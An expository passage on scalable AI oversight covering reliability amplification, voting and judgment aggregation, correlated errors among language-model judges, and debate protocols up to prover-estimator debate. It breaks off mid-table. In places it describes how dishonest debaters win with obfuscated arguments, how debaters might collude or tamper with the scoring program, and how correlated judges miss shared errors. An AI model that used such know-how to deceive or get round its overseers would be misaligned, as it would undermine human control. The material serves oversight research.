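Christiano proposed a version of von Neumann's method for AI systems in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. He was more concerned with the small chance ε that a copy of the model behaves like an adversary than with ordinary mistakes. Ordinary amplification increases this chance, because a composite that relies on ten copies is about ten times as likely to include a bad one. Reliability amplification is meant to bring the chance back down after each round.

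In his procedure, three copies discuss a problem and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. The procedure fails if two copies are adversarial, but the chance of that is only about 3ε². If one is adversarial, the other two have to recognise each other's proposals as good, and even a modest ability to do so reduces the risk.

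The process only works if the original failure rate is low enough. Consider the best case, where two good copies always outvote a bad one. A round that consults ten copies and then takes a vote of three reduces the failure rate only if that rate starts below roughly 0.35%. If it starts at 0.1%, consulting ten copies raises it to about 1% and the vote lowers it to 0.03%, so repeated rounds keep reducing it. If it starts at 1%, consulting ten copies raises it to nearly 10% and the vote lowers it only to 2.6%, so it grows with repeated rounds until the system almost always fails.

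Christiano pointed out several ways this is harder than checking a computer's arithmetic. A request for a plan, unlike a sum, may have many good answers. If there are 99 good plans and one bad one, and the copies cannot tell which is which, three copies will usually propose three different plans and the vote cannot push the risk below 1%. When a task requires a sequence of actions, the copy whose first step wins may be the only one that can supply the next. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a much more capable adversary could persuade the other two. Checking each other also leaves the copies less time to work on the problem.

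The arithmetic also assumes that failures are rare and could happen on any question. If most copies fail on certain questions, voting makes failure on those questions more likely, as it does for the misled overseers. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. Suppose every copy gets the same 1% of steps wrong in the chain of 100 steps. Each step is still 99% reliable on average, but with three votes the chain's reliability is still 37%.

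Voting reduced error in the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment described earlier. It could complete the puzzle only because the correct move was the most common answer at every position the models reached.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

A group can reach one verdict by voting on the parts of a question and another by voting on the question as a whole, even if no member changes their mind. Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2002 paper, which founded much of the theory of judgment aggregation, starts from this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. In the standard example, a court of three judges must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

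| | Valid contract? | Did she break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly. List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. On connected questions like these, no rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can turn every possible set of consistent opinions into a complete and consistent group opinion.

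The two procedures also differ in how often they give the right answer. Suppose 101 independent overseers are each right 60% of the time on each of two premises. If both premises are true, the group accepts the conclusion about 96% of the time when it votes on the premises, but only about 0.2% of the time when it votes on the conclusion, because each overseer gets both premises right, and so accepts the conclusion, only 36% of the time. If one premise is false, the group wrongly accepts the conclusion about 2% of the time when it votes on the premises and almost never when it votes on the conclusion.

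Voting on the conclusion is very sound here but almost entirely incomplete. For a large group to accept a true conclusion that rests on two premises, each overseer must be right about each premise more than 71% of the time. With ten premises, the threshold rises to 93%.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared the two procedures in 2006 and found that voting on the premises is always better for reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, it is usually better, but not always. For example, if there are only three overseers, each is right 52% of the time, and each premise is as likely to be true as false, voting on the conclusion is right about 68% of the time and voting on the premises about 64%. Both do worse than always saying no, which would be right 75% of the time because the conclusion is false three times in four.

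Amplification resembles voting on the premises, since it settles each subquestion separately and passes the answers up. This is more reliable than voting on the conclusion as long as the overseers are competent on every subquestion. But if one premise is false and so plausible that 60% of the overseers accept it, voting on the premises leads 101 overseers to the false conclusion about 96% of the time, while voting on the conclusion still leads them to reject it. Someone who looked at the whole question might also notice that the answer was absurd without knowing which premise was wrong. An amplification tree lacks this check if its members see only pieces of the question.

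### How often different models make the same mistakes

If the overseers are language models, people can measure how independent they are by giving them the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent ones would, and one means complete agreement.

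Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Because strong models tend to share mistakes more than weak ones do, they are less useful for checking each other.

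*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler test, which measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models with nothing obvious in common.

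Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because two models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong. This would affect accurate models most, so it could exaggerate the trend with capability, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 60% and 33%.

Combining votes from copies of one model reduces error much less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models, which checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. When they sampled the same model several times with some randomness, the median error correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples barely improved accuracy. For openly available models from different families, the correlation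 was about 0.6. These correlations are between hidden scores that Li and Hai assume lie behind the votes, so they are higher than plain correlations between right and wrong answers.

Correlated errors are a serious problem for reliability amplification, which takes its votes from copies of one model. A majority vote among three copies reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8% if their errors are independent, but not if they fail on the same questions. Resampling may help more on long tasks, where a copy can make mistakes at many points, than on a single yes-or-no judgment.

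Li and Hai also derive the lowest error rate a majority vote can reach, however many voters are added, assuming that everything the voters share comes from one normally distributed factor. For voters who are each right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, their formula gives an error of about 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains essentially the same formula.

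*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging models' Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of unknown quantities, removed their random error but left the error they shared. After the researchers subtracted each question's average error within each run, the remaining errors of different samples from one model were almost uncorrelated. When they subtracted only each question's average across runs, the correlation was as high as 0.65 for one model, because some runs used different versions of the prompt and samples from the same run shared its effect. Between different models, the errors before any subtraction had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

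### Panels of model judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some use a panel of these judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

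Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 have about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. On the 319 questions where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Unanimous independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

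Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors of any pair. By the same formula, samples of ten human annotators were equivalent to about four to six independent votes, though this comparison favors the humans because their majority defined the correct answers. People also disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings. But even on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

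Other panels have also failed to outperform their best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports this for 15 models answering legal questions, and *SLMJury* (2026) reports it for small models judging whether answers were correct.

| Test | Panel accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relation between two sentences | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
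| Kohli, choosing the better of two responses | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *SLMJury*, best panel of three | 89.61% | 89.55% |

Comparing a panel with the best single model is a little unfair to the panel, because identifying that model requires knowing the correct answers. Without them, a panel at least protects against picking a bad judge. But panels also fall short of what independent voting would achieve, whether or not the best model is known. Kohli found that more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of this gap. The best stable method closed 11% of it on one dataset and less on the others.

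A judge that shares a model's mistakes also grades that model too generously. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged answers without seeing the correct solutions. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

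Kim and colleagues found that a judge that uses its own answers as the answer key overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts the mistakes it shares with them, and underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own are wrong. Underrating is the more worrying error when the judge oversees a model more capable than itself.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of different models were weakly enough correlated for committee voting to be effective in practice. It also describes committees as useful against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. This is plausible, since an attack designed for one model may not work on another. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated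 judge and found that the two still made many of the same mistakes.

A low average correlation between models does not guarantee that combining their judgments will reduce error. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that any method that selects one of the models' answers must fail when every model is wrong, and proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often that happens. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. On 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), every model was wrong, which is more than twice the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and errors in the answer key may account for some of them. The limit applies only to selecting among complete answers, so a tree that breaks a problem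 into parts might still solve one that no model can solve alone.

Li and Hai found that a panel can do better by changing how many votes it requires. If accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one, the panel should require more than a simple majority. Choosing the number by weighing these two errors reduced the panels' losses by about 13%, and allowing for correlated errors brought the total reduction to about 16%. But if the models' errors are more correlated on bad answers than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a weaker sign of quality than a divided vote. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore proposes estimating when a panel is likely to agree on a false claim and checking those claims against outside evidence.

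In the test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. When the models that are right are in the minority, they lose a vote. They can win only if they can show the overseer why the others are wrong.

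## What debate guarantees in theory and on which assumptions

A model that alone knows the right answer loses a vote, but it can win a debate by showing the judge one flaw in the popular answer. Several theorems describe when this works. They build on the fact that if a debater has to spell out a false answer to a large question in detail, at least one part of it will be false, and her opponent needs to find only one such part.

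### How an opponent helps a weak judge

Suppose a judge wants to know how many prime numbers there are from 0 to 15. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test all 16. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice claims seven. Under rules adapted from an example by Irving and colleagues, she must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Bob picks one half, Alice does the same for that half, and they continue until they reach a single number.

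| Range | True count | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Suppose Alice claims that a range of 16 numbers contains seven primes, when it really contains six. She splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way, until she is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge checks only four sums and whether 15 is prime. If Alice had said six, she could have given true counts at every split, and Bob would have had no false claim to attack.

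Without Bob, the judge would have to guess which half to look at in each split, and would reach the false claim about 15 only one time in 16. For a range of about a million numbers, Bob needs 20 splits to expose a single error, while a judge guessing alone would find it about one time in a million.

The table shows one path through a game tree, which contains every way the game could go. Alice chooses the next branch at some points, and Bob chooses at others. Alice has a winning strategy if she can choose branches that lead to a win whatever Bob does. After she says seven, she has no such strategy, because every possible split leaves Bob a good reply. The right answer depends on the whole tree, but with two good players the judge needs to see only one path.

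### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that two perfect debaters can lead a judge of modest ability to the right answer on a very wide range of questions. They state the exact result using two terms from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if the time grows exponentially, for example by doubling with every symbol added to the question. It includes the problems of who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play and what state a simulation without randomness reaches after exponentially many steps.

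The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H such that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, always gives the right answer. If q is the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the statements, the answer is yes exactly when

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice chooses the even-numbered statements (x₀, x₂, ...), trying to make H return 1, and Bob chooses the rest, trying to make it return 0. The proof takes two lines because complexity theorists already knew how to write every problem in PSPACE in this alternating form, which Irving and colleagues recognized as a debate.

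With less help, the same judge can decide fewer problems, as far as anyone knows.

| Help the judge gets | Class of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Does this timetable contain a clash? |
| One message from one adviser | NP | Is there a timetable without a clash? |
| One statement from each of two debaters | Σ₂P | Is there a plan that works under every combination of events? |
| Polynomially many statements from two debaters | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in this board game? |

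An adviser can prove that a working timetable exists by showing it to the judge. But nobody knows a general way to prove in a short message that no timetable works. Most complexity theorists believe the four classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

The comparison changes if the judge can question one adviser at length and choose the questions at random. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such a judge can also decide every problem in PSPACE, without Bob. Shamir's method translates the whole computation into algebra, so the judge needs a complete mathematical description of it. No such description exists when one of the steps is to ask a person whether a clause in a contract is fair. Complexity theorists model this step as a query to an oracle, which returns answers without showing how it reached them. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the result for two debaters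 holds for computations with an arbitrary oracle, but the result for one adviser does not.

Chen and colleagues would still prefer to do without the second debater because, they argue, debate needs two models of equal ability, the right incentives, and at least one model that tells the truth. They prove that one adviser is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. An adviser who wants a false result then has to misreport more than that fraction, so spot checks are likely to catch her. If that fraction is 1%, 300 random checks will find at least one false answer more than 95% of the time. One adviser is also enough if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial.

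To keep a verdict from depending on a few human answers, Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This helps with occasional slips but not with questions that most people get wrong. Some questions are also not robust at all. For example, one badly worded clause can ruin a contract of a thousand clauses, and checking 300 of them at random would miss it 70% of the time.

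### What fails without each assumption

Irving and colleagues present the link to complexity theory as an analogy, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls the analogy promising. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, that the game is zero-sum, and that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Any of these assumptions may fail in real debates.

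Unlimited computing power matters because the honest debater has to know the details behind the answer. Alice can defend the true number of primes below 2^1000 only if she knows how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob can refute a false number only if he knows which half's count is wrong. No real computer could work this out, and if both debaters are guessing, the one with the true answer has no advantage.

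Optimal play matters because one mistake can be enough to lose. If Bob picks the wrong half once, Alice may then have only a true claim to defend, so she can win with a false answer. If he picks correctly 95% of the time, he makes no mistakes in four splits 81% of the time, but in 20 splits only 36% of the time.

So Bob has to be about as capable as Alice. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both and letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which should make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute. One side may still benefit from speaking first, but the designers can measure this advantage and have the debaters argue each question twice, switching roles the second time. The incentive to gamble is harder to remove. A debater who expects to lose risks nothing by trying a misleading argument, unless the judge gives graded scores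 that penalize a bad defeat more than a narrow one.

The judge's last decision also has to be right. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 127 and the judge believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. If Alice gives the correct count of 31 primes, Bob leads the debate to 91 and the judge rules against her. If she says 32, she wins. The theorem still holds, because optimal play gives the right answer according to the judge H, who counts 32 primes. More skilful debaters do not help, since they are more likely to discover the judge's error about 91.

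If the game is not zero-sum, a debater may gain more by ignoring the opponent's mistakes in return for the same treatment. Giving both debaters a bonus for honesty would require the judge to have some other way to recognise honesty, and two debaters who support each other's lies can look honest. A debater who tampers with the scoring program so that both sides win would also remove the opponent's reason to object.

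The 2018 method also has a problem with random processes. If Alice reports how a noisy simulation turned out, she can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob then has no single bad step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Five years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, limited the work the honest debater has to do. Its protocols start from a procedure of T steps, which can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, and some of the steps require human judgment. The honest debater does work proportional to T log T, not much more than carrying out the procedure once, and still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

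In the simplest protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. For a contract of a thousand clauses, a person might read one clause instead of all of them. Bob can find a mistake by going through the written steps in order until he reaches the first wrong one. This protocol relies on cross-examination, which lets the participants question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. In a protocol without cross-examination, Alice states where the computation stands halfway through and Bob picks a half, much as in the prime example. In both protocols, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the procedure is.

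During training, the debaters predict what a person would say at each step, and only the disputed step goes to an actual person. This saves much human time but requires the debaters to predict human judgments very accurately.

The guarantee also covers fewer problems than the 2018 theorem. Alice may propose a solution and argue for it, and the debate is then about whether her argument holds. But a person must be able to check the argument by reading all of it, given enough time. If an AI system reaches a correct conclusion in a way that nobody could write out at reasonable length, these protocols cannot establish that the conclusion is correct.

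### A judge who answers with chance

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the doubly-efficient protocols can treat each human judgment as a random draw that comes out yes with some fixed probability. In a procedure of a million steps, a dishonest Alice could then misstate every probability by one in a million. Nobody would notice errors that small, but together they might change the verdict.

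The theorem therefore requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing the probabilities of the human judgments by at most η changes the probability of a yes verdict by at most K × η. If K is small, tiny changes to many judgments cannot add up to a large change in the probability of a yes verdict.

At each step, Alice states the probability of a yes. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum decides the step's answer, so neither debater controls it. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then asks people that step's question many times and compares the share of yes answers with the probability Alice stated.

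The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters look at the study. Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw, and Bob wins otherwise.

With this protocol, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Because the theorem assumes that the randomness is new in every debate, the judge can make errors less likely by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. With 101 debates, that verdict is right about 98% of the time, by the same reasoning as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

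The number of human judgments grows with K² but does not depend on T. Even if K is 1, the protocol with its published constants still requires about 20 million answers on the disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. These constants are probably far from the best possible, and a version of the proof checked with the computer program Lean uses different ones.

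Raters can also be wrong, which is a different problem from disagreeing with each other. If three quarters of them see a flaw in a sound study, Alice wins by predicting that fraction, and the review leaves the study out. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, systematic human error is still a major problem for the correctness of debate, and all current protocols, including the newer prover-estimator debate, are insufficient in at least some way.

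### How much of a debate the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge can read and still decide correctly. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the fewest bits the judge must inspect to get the right answer, whatever a dishonest debater does. The bits can come from the question or from the debate transcript, which can be any length.

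Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates can solve the problem. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

The main result extends this to every problem that debates of polynomial length can decide. In an ordinary debate, the judge may have to do a lot of work after hearing both sides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice write out that work too, gate by gate, so that Bob can point to a mistake in it. The number of bits the judge reads is then at most proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. They also prove the converse, that polynomial-length debates can decide every problem with a query complexity this low.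 These problems are exactly the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed set of hints for each question length.

The judge cannot do much better than this. A judge who reads k bits one at a time, using each to choose where to look next, has fewer than 2^k places it could read, so it needs at least log₂ n readings if the answer could depend on any of the question's n bits. Letting the judge make random choices lowers this minimum by at most three readings, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

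Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum, but their upper bound depends on how much work the judge would otherwise have to do. If that work takes a circuit of n² gates, where n is the question's length in bits, the bound is still only about 43 bits.

But the theorem assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly and checks the gate without error. A judge who misreads each of 23 bits 1% of the time reads them all correctly only 79% of the time. If the judge gets one digit of Bob's number wrong, they check a different gate, and if that gate is correct, Alice wins with a false answer. There is so little to read that the judge can easily reduce such errors by reading everything three times.

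Mistakes about the substance are more serious, because the verdict rests on a single check and a debater chooses where the judge looks. In a vote among 101 overseers, one mistaken vote rarely matters. The check is also much easier in the theorem, where the judge verifies a logic gate, than in practice, where the judge might need knowledge and care to decide whether a contract clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate needs when it includes questions about human values, or when the debaters have limited computing power.

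### A person who may get the check wrong

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops the assumption that the verifier makes no mistakes. In its setting, a person questions one language model, with no opposing debater. In each round, the person asks for some detail of the model's claim and checks it. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

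Their analysis uses two error rates. The first is q, the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The other is 1 − c, where c is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the false claim through, so the claim passes a round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying this figure over all the rounds gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, even if the model adapts its answers to what the person asks. For the person to accept a true claim, the model must also give a usable answer in every round. If it does so with probability at least a each time, the person accepts a true claim after n rounds with probability at least (a × c)^n. More rounds therefore give more protection against false claims but make it more likely that an error will cause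 a true one to be rejected.

One of their examples is a claim about the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. Multiplying the tables in full exposes any error if the person does it correctly, which Zhang and colleagues assume happens 93.8% of the time. A false claim therefore gets through up to 6.2% of the time. A quicker test, named after Rūsiņš Freivalds, multiplies the tables by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time.

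If the person carries out each quick test correctly about 99% of the time and the model gives usable answers 99% of the time, five tests reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 3.3%, while a true claim still passes at least 91.1% of the time. Five is the only number of tests for which the formulas guarantee accepting at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. With four, the limit on false claims is 6.5%, and with six or more, the guarantee for true claims falls below 90%.

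Smaller checks are not always better, though. Their advantage in this example depends on how hard each task is assumed to be. If Zhang and colleagues halve the mental load they assume for the full multiplication, it also meets both targets, with a limit of 3.4% on false claims.

In another example, a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule fails only one requirement, a check of one chosen at random has a 1% chance of landing on it. Suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. A schedule then has to pass 332 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad one to 5%, and a good schedule has almost no guaranteed chance of passing them all.

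If Bob, the opponent, always finds the conflict and points to it, the organiser needs only one check. The organiser then accepts a bad schedule at most 10% of the time and a good one at least 90% of the time. A majority vote among three independent checkers would reduce the 10%.

Zhang and colleagues have not measured c for real people. They ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the fixed checks that their theorems require. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 151 true first answers and 47 false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones without Sonnet changing its answer. On 513 harder questions, the shares were 25% for true first answers and 32% for false ones.

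An average success rate is not enough to measure c, because the bound has to hold for every check, whatever the model might have said beforehand. For example, a model can make a simple comparison much easier to get wrong by giving the organiser two accurate session times in different time zones.

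## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

The theorems about debate assume an honest debater who can find the flaw in a false argument. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob finds it by checking every step that Alice has written down. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument people can judge step by step may be too long to write out, even if a model reaches the same conclusion by a short computation. The debaters then have to pick out a small part of the argument for the judge, and sometimes Bob knows that the argument is wrong but not where the flaw is.

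### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests of debate in which both the debaters and the judges were people. The questions were physics problems, for example about icebergs or a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of careful reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the questions were hard for them.

Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. The new rules required explicit claims, so that debaters could not avoid the weak parts of their case. If a debater changed the meaning of an earlier statement, the opponent could question one of the debater's teammates who had seen only the debate up to that statement. But a dishonest debater could still break a false answer into a tree of plausible claims, a few of them wrong, without either side being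 able to tell which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could see, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. A few wrong steps are enough to make the argument fail, but it is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find one. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

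A dishonest debater can also claim that a correct argument has a flaw neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. With less than half of each argument's tree of claims expanded, there were already around 30 claims. Among the claims the judge would decide directly, the largest disagreement was between a debater who was almost 100% sure and one who was 96% sure. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

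### How to hide a flaw from oneself

A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a museum is open on Mondays, and there is a coin in a sealed box. She makes two claims:

1. The coin shows heads.
2. If the coin shows heads, the museum is open on Mondays.

In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So claim 2 is false if the coin shows heads, and claim 1 is false if it shows tails. Exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which without opening the box. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way using another sealed coin. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

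Any judge would notice that the coin has nothing to do with the museum, but in the physics debates the dishonest debater chose subclaims that sounded relevant. Each was probably true if her answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong. After enough repetitions, she was either defending something true or had collected so many false assumptions that she could easily support her answer.

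### A number that nobody can factorise

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors besides 1 and itself. She picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he knows no practical way to always tell which. If he did, he could keep splitting the range in the false statement until he found a factor.

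Bob argues in turn that a primality test shows the number is not prime, and he can prove that the test is reliable. His proof has two parts: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about such numbers. Alice replies that one of the two parts must be wrong, though she cannot say which, so the judge now hears the same complaint about both arguments.

The two arguments differ in what the debaters know. Their mathematical concepts let them quickly recognise whether a proposed lemma is correct, so if Bob's proof had a flaw, they could work out which part contained it. They have no such understanding of which range of numbers contains a factor. Debate would work if the judge could tell these situations apart.

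Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate. Bob could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factorising the number, so Alice's failure to point to a mistake is good evidence that there is none. In the physics arguments, the honest debater had no such obvious difference to use. A reader of the report suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to justify it.

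If debaters cannot be relied on to find flaws, the judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. If it is small, the debaters might as well write it all down and have a model trained to imitate a person check each step. Debaters limited to polynomial time can then establish only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short written proof that a judge can check using random choices. As far as anyone knows, MA is much smaller than PSPACE, the class the 2018 theorem covers.

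### The same problem in amplification

In amplification, the overseer can split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, even though no debater is trying to hide anything. Barnes called this the equivalent of an obfuscated argument. Suppose the overseer divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into a million ranges and asks a separate copy of the model whether each range contains a factor. Each copy can honestly reply that its range almost certainly does not, and nearly all of these replies are true. An overseer who concludes from them that RSA-2048 has no factor is wrong, and distillation trains the next model to give that wrong answer directly.

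A good decomposition may produce a tree with a true answer at the top that looks much the same as a tree with a false one. Barnes pointed out that an overseer cannot always tell the two apart without unpacking the whole tree, which amplification was supposed to avoid. The problem remains even if every human and every copy of the model is honest.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, June 2025) proposed a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to express reasonable uncertainty about where it might be. The paper calls Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. The rules below follow its July 2026 revision, with the rewards scaled so that the smallest is 1.

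1. Alice answers the question with yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a reward of 1 if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make it depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
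4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains r times the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the claim under debate. The multiplier rises to r², then r³, and so on.
6. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the current claim is true, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with the judge's decision.

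Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose a bridge has three supports and needs repair if at least two are cracked. All three are cracked, but the judge has time to look at a photograph of only one. Alice truthfully says the bridge needs repair. If r is 3, the first comparison has a multiplier of 3, and the second, with the judge's decision, has a multiplier of 9. The table shows Alice's average rewards against three strategies Bob might use.

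| Bob's probabilities | Opening | First comparison | Judge's decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for repair, 100% for each crack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
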